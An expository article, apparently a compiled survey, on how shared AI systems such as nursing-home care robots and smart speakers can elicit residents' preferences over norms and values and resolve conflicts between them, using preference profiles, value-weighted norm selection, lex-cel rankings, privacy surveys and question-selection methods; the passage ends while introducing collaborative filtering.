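# Eliciting users' preferences over norms and resolving their conflicts in shared AI systems

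## What it means for users to disagree about a shared system's norms

*Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) starts with a care robot in the common room of a nursing home. The robot can talk to residents, assist them, operate other devices and play music. Some residents like the music and others would rather do without it while they do something else, so the right choice depends on who is in the room. Smart speakers in family kitchens, voice assistants in meeting rooms and language-model agents that take instructions from a whole team raise the same problem. Researchers have to find out how each person wants the system to behave, then turn wishes that may conflict into rules it can follow. Their work draws on multi-agent systems, privacy studies and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

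### Norms, contexts and preference profiles

A norm is a rule that permits, prohibits or requires an action in a given context. It consists of a precondition (the context), an action, and an operator (permission, prohibition or obligation). The norm "In the evening, do not play music" has evening as its precondition, playing music as its action and prohibition as its operator. Serramia and colleagues argue that expressing a robot's behaviour as norms makes it easier to tell residents what the robot will do, because people already understand norms and one general norm can replace many specific ones.

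Their own formalism leaves out obligations. It starts from judgements about whether an action is appropriate, and a resident who finds afternoon music appropriate is not necessarily asking for it every afternoon. To infer an obligation, the system would also need to know whether she finds it inappropriate to leave the action out. If she thinks it inappropriate for the robot *not* to call a nurse when somebody falls, she wants a norm that requires the call.

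A context is the set of circumstances in which someone judges an action, such as who is present or what data the system is about to share. Some contexts are more general than others. Laughing suits a birthday party but not a funeral, and Serramia and colleagues say that "social gathering" generalises these two contexts because it covers both. Contexts can also be combined into more specific ones, such as "evening and visitors present", which is more specific than "evening".

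A norm preference is a user's judgement that an action is appropriate or inappropriate in a context. A preference profile collects one user's norm preferences. Formally it is a function *p* that assigns a number to each pair of an action *a* and a context *c*: *p*(*a*, *c*) = 1 if the user finds the action appropriate there, −1 if she finds it inappropriate, and 0 if her preference is unknown. Imagine three residents and the single action of playing music in the common room:

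| Context | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time of day | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Afternoon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Evening | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A zero here means that the resident's preference is unknown. Reading it as indifference would be a mistake, and reading it as consent would be worse. Real profiles will have many zeros because, as Serramia and colleagues note, people are reluctant to spend effort defining their preferences.

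Ruth has said nothing about evenings specifically, but she disagrees with Omar and Lena about them because she approved of music at any time, which includes evenings. The definition in *Multi-user Norm Consensus* covers such cases. An action is in dispute in context *c* if one user approves of it in *c* or a more general context, while another disapproves of it in *c* or a more specific one. By this test, music is also in dispute in the context "any time", since that includes evenings. The printed condition applies only when the approval is at least as general as the disapproval. It therefore leaves out a resident who wants no music at all and another who wants it on Sundays. They surely disagree about Sundays too, and the procedure the paper builds on the definition treats them as disagreeing.

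Ruth and Omar approve of playing music in the afternoon, but the system doesn't have Lena's view, so it has found neither agreement nor disagreement. It could settle this by asking her one question. If she answers yes, "in the afternoon, playing music is permitted" becomes a consensus norm, which is a norm that follows from preferences on which all users agree.

A profile can hold only what somebody can state. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can articulate as rules, from implicit ones, which people recognise and enforce but cannot phrase precisely. Its example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. That distance matters for a robot that moves among elderly people, but it is hard to see which row of the table it would go in.

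### Why preferences attach to contexts

The practice of tying preferences to contexts comes largely from privacy research, particularly Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which she set out in a 2004 law review article. On her account, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. Suppose a resident tells a nurse about her sleeping pills. If the nurse tells the doctor, that fits what everyone expects of medical care. If the robot mentions the pills to her card partners, it breaches those expectations, even though she had already shared the same fact with the nurse.

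Users cannot sensibly answer "May the robot share your health information?" unless the question specifies a recipient and an occasion, and a system that asks it anyway will store a number that means little. Serramia and colleagues use privacy as their motivating example but extend the scheme to any action, including those involving music. Leibo and colleagues make a similar argument about speech: a writing assistant for fantasy games may describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. They add that one person will hold different standards for different occasions. Some apparent contradictions in a person's answers therefore arise because the questioner did not distinguish between two contexts.

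### Outcomes, norms and values

Elicitation means finding out a person's preferences by asking, observing or predicting. It can target the outcome the person wants right now, the norm she wants in general, or the values she ranks highest. A value, such as privacy, rest or self-determination, is a general standard by which a person judges actions. A value system is a set of values and one person's ranking of them, though some researchers use numerical weights instead. Ruth's value system might rank company first, then rest, then self-determination, while Omar's might contain the same three values with rest first.

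Two people can agree on one of these targets and disagree on another. Ruth and Omar both tell the robot to stop the music at four o'clock on a Tuesday. Ruth has a phone call to make and will want the music back in ten minutes, while Omar has come to think that a common room should be quiet all day. They want the same outcome but opposite norms, and a robot that learned only from commands would record two identical events. Conversely, both may accept the norm that permits afternoon music but want different outcomes on a day when Omar has a headache and wants silence while Ruth wants a waltz.

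Likewise, people can agree on a norm without sharing the same value priorities. Omar and Lena both want evening music prohibited, Omar because he puts rest first, and Lena because she puts self-determination first and thinks nobody should have to listen to what they did not choose. If the robot could hand out headphones, Lena would no longer object, but Omar still would, because he finds any activity in the room tiring after dinner. Conversely, two residents who both rank well-being highest may want opposing norms because one finds music cheering and the other finds it stressful.

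Researchers disagree about whether to elicit users' values or their preferences over norms. Serramia and colleagues choose norm preferences, arguing that values are more abstract and that different users understand the same value differently, especially privacy. Asking directly about actions and contexts should then give more accurate norms. This is plausible, but they did not test it, as their experiments measured computing time on synthetic preference graphs and involved no users. A profile of direct judgements also provides no answer for contexts that nobody has asked about, whereas it might at least be possible to infer one from a person's values.

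Better elicitation can resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding, but not those in which users want incompatible things. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together despite misalignment "that cannot be argued away", because they have mechanisms for resolving conflicts. They reject what they describe as a common picture in AI research, in which people share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand each other. The nursing home probably has both kinds of disagreement. Omar may object to evening music only because he imagines it loud, and a question about volume would then end the dispute. But if Ruth wants music at eight and Omar wants silence at eight, a more accurate record of their wishes only makes the conflict clearer, and the robot still needs a way to decide what to do.

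### Conflicts between rules and conflicts between people

Smart-home engineers also use the word "conflict" for interference between automation rules. Residents automate their devices with rules of the form "if this happens, do that", and rules that look sensible individually can interfere with each other. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a robot vacuum that cleans the entrance hall on schedule and sets off the motion sensor. Under a second rule, motion counts as a sign that someone is present. A third rule unlocks the front door by day when someone is present, so the door unlocks while nobody is home. In another of the paper's examples, an energy-saving rule switches off a smart plug at night, which cuts power to the security camera.

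A person living alone could write all of these rules and run into the same trouble, because it doesn't come from disagreement between users. The home does something no one wanted, and the remedy is a better model of the devices and their surroundings. Marghalani and colleagues gave a language model a graph of which devices physically affect which others, and tested it on 203 rules across 70 apartments. Its F1 score for classifying conflicts (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.59 to 0.79, and to 0.95 once they added worked examples to the prompt.

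Chaki, Bouguettaya and Mistry (2020), in *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes*, study conflicts between residents. One resident studies in the living room in the evening with the television off, while another likes to watch it then. One prefers the air conditioning between 20°C and 22°C, the other between 25°C and 27°C. By their definition, requests conflict only if they come from different users, concern the same place and overlap in time, and the devices cannot satisfy them all. In these examples, the preferences are clear and the devices work properly. Better engineering can detect the conflict, but someone still has to give way or the household has to compromise.

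This definition concerns outcomes, meaning who wants which setting, where and when. Chaki and colleagues infer these wishes from each resident's history of use, and they say that they treat habits, preferences and requirements as interchangeable. That is convenient but risky. A woman who never adjusts the thermostat because her husband always does it first has no history for the system to learn from, but she may well have a preference.

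The two kinds of conflict can coincide, which is perhaps why the literature tends not to distinguish them. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) lists differing user preferences as one of many forms of rule interference. It describes a heating application that needs the window shut and a ventilation application that needs it open. A resident who installed both has a configuration to fix, but if one resident installed the first for warmth and another installed the second for fresh air, any fix favors one of them over the other.

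### What shared devices let each user set today

Serramia and colleagues wrote in 2024, citing a 2020 security review, that assistants such as Alexa let only one user define preferences and cannot tell users apart. The second claim was already out of date. Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa can recognize the voices of multiple users* (2017) reported that Alexa could route messages and play music from a family plan according to who was speaking, and that Google Home could already tell voices apart before then.

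In 2026 all three large smart speaker makers offer settings for each person. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, a person whose voice is recognised gets their own calendar, messages, reminders and default music service. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes similar features, and Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* gives a limit of six users in a shared home. Guests who ask for music get someone else's settings. A HomePod plays it from the primary user's account, and a Google speaker uses the default service of the first person who set up voice recognition.

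Most of these settings, such as calendars, avoid disagreement by applying only to the person who speaks. Music can cause disagreement because everyone in the room hears it. Amazon advertises that Alexa+, its newer assistant, picks songs by the speaker's own preferences rather than by what the household has been playing together. In the nursing home, the preferences of whoever spoke last would then determine the music for everyone in the common room.

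A few settings resemble norms. The owner of an Echo speaker can restrict voice purchases to recognised voices and then choose which household members may buy, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Google lets household members filter what a speaker will do, either for everyone or just for guests and children. They can also schedule a "Downtime", when the device ignores most commands, though alarms and timers still work, according to Google's *Set up Digital Wellbeing*. Android Authority (2024) reported that until January 2024 only the person who set up the device could manage these controls.

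Several people can now change a shared system's settings, but many shared matters still have only one setting. Voice recordings, which are among the data that raise concerns in the 2024 paper, are an example. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* describes automatic deletion as an account setting. If one member wants nothing kept and her brother wants everything kept, the same setting applies to both, although she can delete the recordings under her own profile afterwards. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, individual profiles work only within a single account.

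These devices also take little account of people who are present but silent. With voice recognition on, a Google speaker withholds personal results from a voice it does not recognise as the owner's. But a smart display can show upcoming appointments to anyone nearby, as Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* warns. None of the settings described here works out a rule from two people's opposing wishes about the same context, so the problem raised in the 2024 complaint remains, although the complaint was wrong about voices and is too strong about preferences.

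### From elicitation to a rule

A resident's opinion becomes a rule in the robot in several stages. The system elicits residents' norm preferences, or the values behind them, and stores them as profiles. It then compares the profiles of the people concerned and looks for norms they all accept. Where the profiles conflict, it can apply an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure for combining several people's preferences into one result, or it can settle the single case through concessions and argument. The robot stores the result as a norm with a precondition, and the norm stands until someone enters or leaves the room or one of the people there changes their mind.

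## How a person's values translate into preferences over norms

A user's values might reveal many of the preferences missing from her profile. For example, a care robot could use the fact that a resident values quiet most to guess her view of vacuuming at seven in the morning. Doing this systematically requires a link between values and norms. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) proposed a link that the group later developed as value-aligned norm selection. They assumed a regulator who chooses rules for a whole society and knows which values that society prefers. The same calculation works for one resident if her own value system replaces society's.

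### What the calculation needs

The method starts from a list of candidate norms. Someone must then judge how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. The 2018 paper's example is the convention of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, which promotes respect. Serramia and colleagues score this relation from −1 (the norm totally demotes the value) to 1 (it totally promotes it), with 0 for no relation. The method also requires the person's value preferences, as a ranking or as weights.

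The candidate norms may conflict or overlap. "Play music on request" conflicts with "play no music", and "no music after 20:00" is redundant if "no music" is already in the set. At a border, a duty to show an identity card and a duty to show a passport are interchangeable, so one is enough. Serramia and colleagues call a set of norms "sound" if it contains no such conflicts or redundancies. The method returns the sound set that best fits the value preferences.

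### Adding up weighted values

The quantitative version scores a norm *n* by multiplying how far it promotes each value *v* by the weight of that value, then adding up the results:

*score*(*n*) = Σᵥ *w*(*v*) × *s*(*n*, *v*)

Here *w*(*v*) is the weight of the value and *s*(*n*, *v*) is the number between −1 and 1. The score of a set of norms is the sum of its members' scores. To find the best set, a solver gives each norm *nᵢ* a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 if it isn't. It maximises Σᵢ *xᵢ* × *score*(*nᵢ*), subject to *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that conflict or overlap. The 2018 version can also account for the cost of introducing each norm and keep the total within a budget.

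In this invented example, two nursing-home residents weigh three values: quiet, enjoyment and choice. Resident 1 gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Resident 2 gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The three candidate norms for the common room are mutually exclusive.

| Norm (invented) | Quiet | Enjoyment | Choice | Score for Resident 1 | Score for Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no music | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
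| B: music on request | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| C: music until 20:00 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

For instance, Norm C's score for Resident 1 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The solver picks C for her and B for Resident 2.

If the robot had asked them only about A and B, Resident 1 would have chosen A and Resident 2 would have chosen B, which looks like a conflict. But their values also rank C, the only norm with a positive score for both. Resident 1 likes C best of the three, and Resident 2 much prefers it to silence. Whether the home should adopt C depends on how it combines several people's preferences, but it now has a compromise to consider. Someone still had to think of C and add it to the list, since the residents' values did not produce it.

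The result can also go into Resident 1's preference profile, as a 1 for music before 20:00 and a −1 for music afterwards. The robot should mark both entries as predictions.

Few people could put a number such as 0.6 on how much they value quiet, so Serramia and colleagues derive the weights from a ranking of values. A value's weight is a constant plus the weights of the values immediately below it. With a constant of 1, Resident 1's ranking gives choice a weight of 1, enjoyment 2 and quiet 3. C still wins with 2.5, but A and B now tie at 0, although her own weights put A ahead of B. The ranking does not show how much more quiet matters to her than enjoyment, so the formula determines that difference.

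In the 2018 paper, the constant is actually a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value to avoid ties, so whether Resident 1 prefers A or B depends on the draw. If the draws are uniform, about one in fifty draws would even put A ahead of C.

Computing time is not much of an obstacle. On the hardest of the generated problems, the solver took about 7 seconds for 1,000 norms and under five minutes for 5,000, and adding values changed these times only slightly. But because the norms and preferences were synthetic, the tests don't show whether anyone would endorse the resulting norms.

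### Ranking without numbers

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) soon criticised their group's own method in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, using an example set in an airport. In the example, a society ranks free movement above safety, which gives the two values weights of 2 and 1. A norm that lets everyone cross the border freely scores 2. A passport check, a security check and a customs form score 1 each, or 3 together. The solver therefore chooses the three checks, even though they serve the less preferred value.

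This counterexample works only because it omits demotion. In the 2018 paper, border checks fully demote free movement and free crossing fully demotes safety. With these demotions included, each check scores 1 − 2 = −1 and free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, so free crossing ranks first.

A narrower form of the objection still holds. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, describe "mediocre norms" that neither promote nor demote the most preferred values but add a little to others. For example, two more norms for the common room might allow music through headphones and a song on birthdays. If each scores 0.5 on enjoyment and 0 on everything else, each adds 0.15 for Resident 1. Their total of 0.3 beats norm A, a total ban that scores 0.2. She might well be happy with that result. But a designer could also double the headphone norm's influence by splitting it into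 a morning norm and an afternoon norm and giving each the original's full score, which is harder to defend.

The qualitative method in the 2020 paper needs only a ranking of the values and a yes or no for whether each norm promotes each value. If a person ranks value *v* above value *v′*, the set of norms that promote *v* ranks above the set that promote *v′*. The method then ranks individual norms with lex-cel, a rule from social choice theory. Each norm gets a list of counts:

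*μ*(*n*) = (*c*₁, *c*₂, …)

Here *c*₁ is the number of top-ranked sets that contain the norm, *c*₂ the number of second-ranked sets that contain it, and so on. To compare two norms, lex-cel finds the first position where their lists differ and ranks the norm with the larger number there higher.

To get from single norms to sets of norms, Serramia and colleagues introduce a reverse procedure called anti-lex-cel. It puts equally ranked norms into classes Ξ₁, Ξ₂ and so on, from best to worst, and counts how many norms a set Ω takes from each:

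*η*(Ω) = (|Ω ∩ Ξ₁|, |Ω ∩ Ξ₂|, …)

It compares these lists in the same way. At the airport, free crossing gets (1, 0) and the three checks get (0, 3), so free crossing ranks higher.

Listing every possible set would take too long, because *n* norms form 2ⁿ sets. Serramia and colleagues prove that a solver can find the same best set if each norm weighs 1 plus the total weight of all norms in lower classes. On the airport list, the six safety norms each weigh 1, so free crossing weighs 7. The qualitative method is therefore also a weighted sum, in which all the lower-ranked norms together can never outweigh a higher-ranked one.

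The number of norms still matters within a class. The method assumes that every candidate is beneficial, so adding one always improves a set. When Serramia and colleagues rank free movement and safety equally, the method selects the three norms requiring checks over the one allowing free crossing only because there are more of them.

When one person is choosing a single norm, the simplest lexicographic rule is to compare the norms' scores on the person's top value and use lower values only to break ties. Resident 1's top value is quiet, on which A scores 1 and C scores 0.5, so she chooses A under this rule, but C under the weighted sum. Resident 2 chooses B under both rules.

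If the home ran lex-cel itself on yes-or-no answers, it would select norm C for Resident 1, because A and C would both count as promoting quiet and C also promotes enjoyment. The answers would not record the difference between full quiet and half quiet, so lex-cel could not take it into account. Strictly speaking, the example breaks the 2020 paper's condition that mutually exclusive norms may not promote the same value. Many compromises will break this condition, because they serve some of the same values as the norms they replace.

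If the home used finer labels that distinguished strong from weak promotion, A could come first again. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of lex-cel for options that satisfy several criteria to different degrees. So even without numbers, how much detail someone decides to record can change which norm Resident 1 appears to want.

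### Who decides what a norm promotes

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues assume a policy maker who knows the domain well enough to list the candidate norms, say how they relate, and decide which values they promote or demote. In a nursing home, that would probably be the manager or the robot's designer. These judgements matter as much as the residents' weights. The paper's airport example seems to swap two labels, saying that the duty to show a passport supports free movement and that permission to cross supports safety. A solver given those labels would impose passport checks on a society that prefers free movement.

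People may also mean different things by the same value. Norm C scores 0.5 on quiet because whoever filled in the table thought of quiet as something people need at night. Suppose Resident 1 sleeps in the afternoon. For her, music until 20:00 demotes quiet, say by −0.5, which lowers C's total to −0.15 and makes A her best norm, even though her value preferences have not changed. A system that used one table of scores for everyone would misjudge which norms she prefers, and if she later objected to afternoon music, it might wrongly raise its estimate of the weight she gives quiet. This difficulty led Serramia, Criado and Luck to ask about norms directly in their 2024 paper.

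The home could let each resident fill in her own scores, but this loses much of the advantage of working with values. With three norms and three values, each resident would have to make nine judgements, compared with three if the home asked about the norms directly. Eliciting values saves effort only when residents can share a table of scores, or when the system can predict the scores some other way.

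*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra) takes a consequentialist view, in which a norm's alignment with a value depends on its outcomes. In the common room, that could mean measuring how loud it gets under norm C. The manager's opinion would then count for less, but somebody would still have to decide what to measure. Average noise over the day and the number of naps interrupted are both reasonable measures of quiet, and they could favour different norms.

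### Whether values can be traded off

The weighted sum lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on another. With Resident 1's weights, two points of enjoyment offset one point of quiet. The lexicographic rule doesn't allow this. If a norm permitting one song at noon scored 0.99 on quiet, she would still have to choose total silence, however much she enjoyed the song.

Neither rule seems right for every value. Plenty of people would trade some quiet for some music, but many would refuse a camera in the bathroom no matter how convenient it was. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, enough convenience always outweighs the loss of privacy. One compromise is to exclude norms that demote a value the person wants protected, then use weights to choose among the rest. If Resident 1 wants quiet protected, this excludes B and still leaves her with C.

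People may also be unable to say which of two values they prefer. The 2018 method allows such a gap in the ranking, but Serramia and colleagues then use the random constants to determine which value weighs more. The same resident could get different norms on two runs of the program without changing her mind. Randomness is an acceptable way to break a tie between equally good options, but a poor way to handle a comparison that someone finds hard.

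*Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) argues against fixing weights in advance, because arbitrary weights bias the result. It also questions whether anyone can measure moral values exactly, since people tend to rely on fuzzy intuition in moral reasoning. Its method represents values with fuzzy numbers, which allow for vague judgements, and searches over a range of admissible weights. Unweighted methods like this can give each option a lowest and a highest possible score.

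This idea works well on the music example. Suppose the robot knows only that Resident 1 ranks quiet first, enjoyment second and choice third, and that her weights add up to 1. Across all weights that fit this ranking, A scores between −0.33 and 1, B between −1 and 0.33, and C between 0.33 and 0.5. C never scores below B, so the robot can rule out B. It can't decide between A and C without knowing how much quiet matters to her. If enjoyment has three times the weight of choice, A scores higher than C when the weight on quiet is above about 0.73. Resident 2 ranks enjoyment first, then choice, then quiet. No weights that fit his ranking put another norm above B, so the robot doesn't need to ask him for exact weights.

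### Whether a ranking holds across contexts

The method gives a person one value system and applies it to every norm on the list. *What Values should an Agent Align with* (Liscio, van der Meer et al., 2022) argues that general values, meant to hold everywhere, are not enough to understand human decisions or to build agents that align with people. It proposes Axies, a procedure in which people and AI together identify the values that matter in a particular context. Quiet, enjoyment and choice are already fairly specific to a common room. In a hospital, the values might include hygiene, and quiet might matter for different reasons.

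A person may rank the same values differently at different times. Suppose Resident 1's grandchildren visit on Sunday afternoons, and during their visits she weights the three values as Resident 2 does. She would then want music on request, but a robot that applied her usual weights would stop the music at 20:00 while the children were still dancing.

Alternatively, she may care about quiet as much as ever that Sunday, but the room is already so noisy that music takes little of it away. Her weights can then stay the same, and the score for how far music demotes quiet should be closer to 0. She makes the same choice in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching what she picks. The difference matters when the home considers another norm for Sundays, such as moving the children to the garden. She may be delighted to get some quiet back if only the score has changed, but may not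 care for the idea if her weights have changed.

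## Asking users, and predicting the answers they have not given

The weights and preference profiles in these calculations usually come from asking people. A robot that needs Ruth's view of 12 candidate norms for the common room could question her in several ways.

| Method | An answer Ruth might give | Burden for 12 norms |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | "Someone who likes to enjoy life is very much like me" | 21 or 40 items, however many norms there are |
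| Judging situations | "Playing music at eight with visitors present is somewhat acceptable" | 12 ratings for each context |
| Pairwise comparison | "I prefer music on request to music until eight" | Up to 66 comparisons |
| Dividing points | "70 points for music on request, 30 for music until eight" | One task, but with 12 options to weigh at once |

### Value questionnaires

The best-known value questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values, including security, self-direction, benevolence and hedonism. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two each, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. One common version has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses one with 21. Some respondents rate nearly every portrait as like them, so researchers subtract each respondent's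 average over all the portraits from their average for each value. If Ruth averages 5.2 on the hedonism portraits and 4.2 overall, her hedonism score is 1.0.

The questionnaire takes a few minutes and ranks all ten values. But the robot would still need somebody to judge which norms promote which values, and Schwartz's list is a poor fit for a common room because it leaves out quiet and privacy. Most research on voice assistants is about privacy, and privacy researchers have their own scales. One is the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale (IUIPC), which asks people how far they agree with statements like "It usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information". Surveys that combine such a scale with concrete questions let researchers check how much a general attitude reveals about someone's preferences over particular norms.

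### Judging concrete situations

A researcher asking about a concrete situation has to decide which details to specify. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives five for any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it flows (the "transmission principle"). For example, "The robot tells Ruth's card partners about her sleeping pills, if she has agreed" specifies all five. The respondent rates the flow from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, and the system can convert the rating directly into an entry in the respondent's preference profile.

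There are too many possible situations to ask each user about all of them. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) chose 8 household devices, 9 types of information, 8 recipients and 13 conditions (counting "no condition" as one), which make 7,488 combinations. Dropping implausible ones, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate, left 3,840. Each participant therefore rated only 82 information flows, all involving the same device and type of information. The survey cost $2,800, took less than six hours and produced usable answers from 1,731 American adults.

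The owner's consent was the only condition with a positive average score for every recipient, ranging from 0.58 to 1.38 on a scale from −2 to 2. Flows for advertising averaged between −1.51 and −1.24. A promise of anonymity made a significant difference in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, while consent, notification and emergencies each made one in at least 85%.

These results don't cover everyone in a shared home, because every question concerned information about the device's owner. "Consent" therefore always meant the owner's consent, although a security camera also films the owner's guests. *Who Cares?*, a 2025 study by Frik, Zhan and colleagues, surveyed 761 US residents about the data of bystanders such as housemates, overnight guests and domestic workers. Some participants imagined owning the device and others imagined being the bystander, and the two groups' ratings did not differ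 significantly. This is mildly encouraging for finding norms that everybody accepts. But the study compared groups of people playing roles, so a particular nanny and her employer may still disagree. The participants also didn't risk their jobs by objecting, as a real nanny might.

In the largest of these surveys on voice assistants, *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021), Abdi, Zhan and colleagues analysed answers from 1,738 people, about half of whom used such an assistant. They built 120 scenarios from 15 types of data and gave each person 24 of them. The recipient had the most influence on whether people found a data flow acceptable. When the recipient was another person, the type of data came next, but when it was a company or an agency, the conditions on the flow mattered more than the type of data.

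Their results also show that general facts about a person add little to the accuracy of predictions. In the published figures, about 62% of the non-neutral answers about sharing with other people were "unacceptable", so always guessing "unacceptable" would be right 62% of the time. Knowing the recipient and the type of data raised accuracy to 71.6%. Adding the purpose and nine facts about the respondent, including her age and her scores on privacy and security questionnaires, raised it only to 72.9%. Naming the user's partner instead of visitors as the recipient multiplied the odds of an "acceptable" answer by about 26, while each extra point of concern about data collection on the IUIPC questionnaire lowered the odds by about 14%. A voice assistant that can ask only a few questions should probably ask about specific situations rather than general facts about the user.

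Abdi and colleagues also searched the answers for general rules that could serve as default settings, and found 17. Sixteen mark a data flow as unacceptable, such as any sharing of banking data or any sharing with advertising agencies. The only permissive rule lets a partner receive the user's data, and it fits just 71% of the relevant answers. As a default, it would be wrong for many people and sometimes dangerous, because partners can use smart devices to spy on or abuse each other, as the researchers point out.

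Even paid volunteers each answered only about a fifth of the questions. The 120 scenarios call for 825 separate ratings, and each person gave about 170 in an average of 14 minutes. That is about five seconds per rating, which leaves little time for thought. At that speed, the full set would take more than an hour.

### Comparing options and dividing points

Many people find it easier to say which of two norms they prefer than to rate either of them. The usual way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a strength *θᵢ* and sets the probability that the person prefers *i* to *j* at

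*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1.1 gives 75%. The system looks for the strengths that make the recorded answers most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so the system can fix one strength at zero.

The model can then predict comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose Ruth's preference strength for music on request is 1.1 higher than for music until eight, which is 1.1 higher than for no music. The difference between music on request and no music is then 2.2, so the model predicts that she would choose music on request 90% of the time. This assumes that all her preferences lie on a single scale. If she prefers the first norm to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, no set of strengths will reproduce her answers.

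For norms, a more serious weakness is that comparisons have no zero point. Ruth can rank three ways for the robot to share her health data while finding all three unacceptable, and the least bad one will still get the highest strength. The robot has to ask at least one more question, such as whether it may share the data at all, before it can enter a 1 or a −1 in her profile.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Twelve norms form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and Ruth may need a separate set for each context. If the robot inserts each new norm into a sorted list, starting from the middle, 12 norms take at most 33 comparisons. But this procedure treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer can put a norm far from its proper place, and no later question will correct it.

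Asking people to divide points among options shows in one step how strongly they feel about each. If Omar has 100 points to divide among values and gives quiet 60, enjoyment 30 and choice 10, the system can use 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 directly as weights. He could also divide the points among norms. Either way, the fixed total prevents him from scoring everything highly, which a rating scale would allow.

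Dividing 100 points among three options is manageable, but with 12 Omar has to keep a running total and will probably give most of the norms a round number or nothing. A zero could mean that he opposes a norm or that he ran out of points. The result also depends on the list, because splitting "quiet" into "quiet mornings" and "quiet evenings" may well attract more points to quiet. And if Omar knows that the home will add up everyone's points, he has a reason to put all 100 on his favourite. Some researchers also ask people to write down their reasons, which can help to distinguish between these cases.

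### Choosing the next question

A system can save its users effort by asking only the questions that matter. One standard approach is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. The system starts with a set of possible profiles for the user and a probability *p* for each. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. The expected gain from a question *q* is the current entropy minus the average entropy that will remain once the user has answered:

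*EIG*(*q*) = *H* − Σₐ *P*(*a*) × *H*(after answer *a*)

Suppose the robot considers four profiles for Lena equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. If she would say yes to afternoon music under two of the profiles and no under the other two, asking her about it would reduce that uncertainty by 1 bit. A question to which she would say yes under only one profile would reduce it by 0.81 bits on average, because the more likely answer, no, rules out only one profile. Careless answers make these reductions much smaller. If Lena's reply matched her real view only three times in four, the question about afternoon music would reduce the uncertainty by just 0.19 bits on average.

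This approach rewards the robot for learning about Lena whether or not the answer affects what it does. Minimax regret focuses on the decision instead. For each option, the system calculates the most the user could lose from that choice, given what it knows about her preferences. It then chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss.

Suppose the robot is again choosing for Resident 1 between no music (A), music on request (B) and music until 20:00 (C), and knows only that she ranks quiet first, enjoyment second and choice third. Norm C could fall short of the best norm by at most 0.5, which happens if she cares only about quiet, since C then scores 0.5 and A scores 1. Norm A could fall short by at most 0.67, which happens if she weighs all three values equally. Norm B could fall short by as much as 2. If the robot had to decide now, it should choose C, because its largest possible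 shortfall is the smallest.

If the robot has time for one question, it can compare how much loss would still be possible after the answers to each candidate. It should ask "Would you rather have no music at all, or music until 20:00?" because either answer brings the possible loss to zero. "Does quiet matter more to you than enjoyment and choice put together?" sounds more fundamental, but if she says yes, the possible loss is still 0.5, because she may care only about quiet or care about it only slightly more than the rest.

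Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which is an advantage with a new user. In its basic form, though, it treats every answer as true, so one hasty reply can permanently rule out the user's real preferences. Information gain can allow for mistakes, but it needs sensible starting probabilities.

In a shared system, the value of a question also depends on what other people have said. Lena's view of afternoon music is worth asking for because her agreement could establish a consensus norm. Her view of the evening could not, because Ruth and Omar already disagree about it.

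### Filling the gaps from other users' answers

Even well-chosen questions become a nuisance if there are too many. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, cite research in which people ignored cookie banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. A user who wants the weather forecast will grant an app access to her contacts just to dismiss the question. Serramia et al. propose using collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. It predicts a user's missing answers from those of people who answered other questions as she did.

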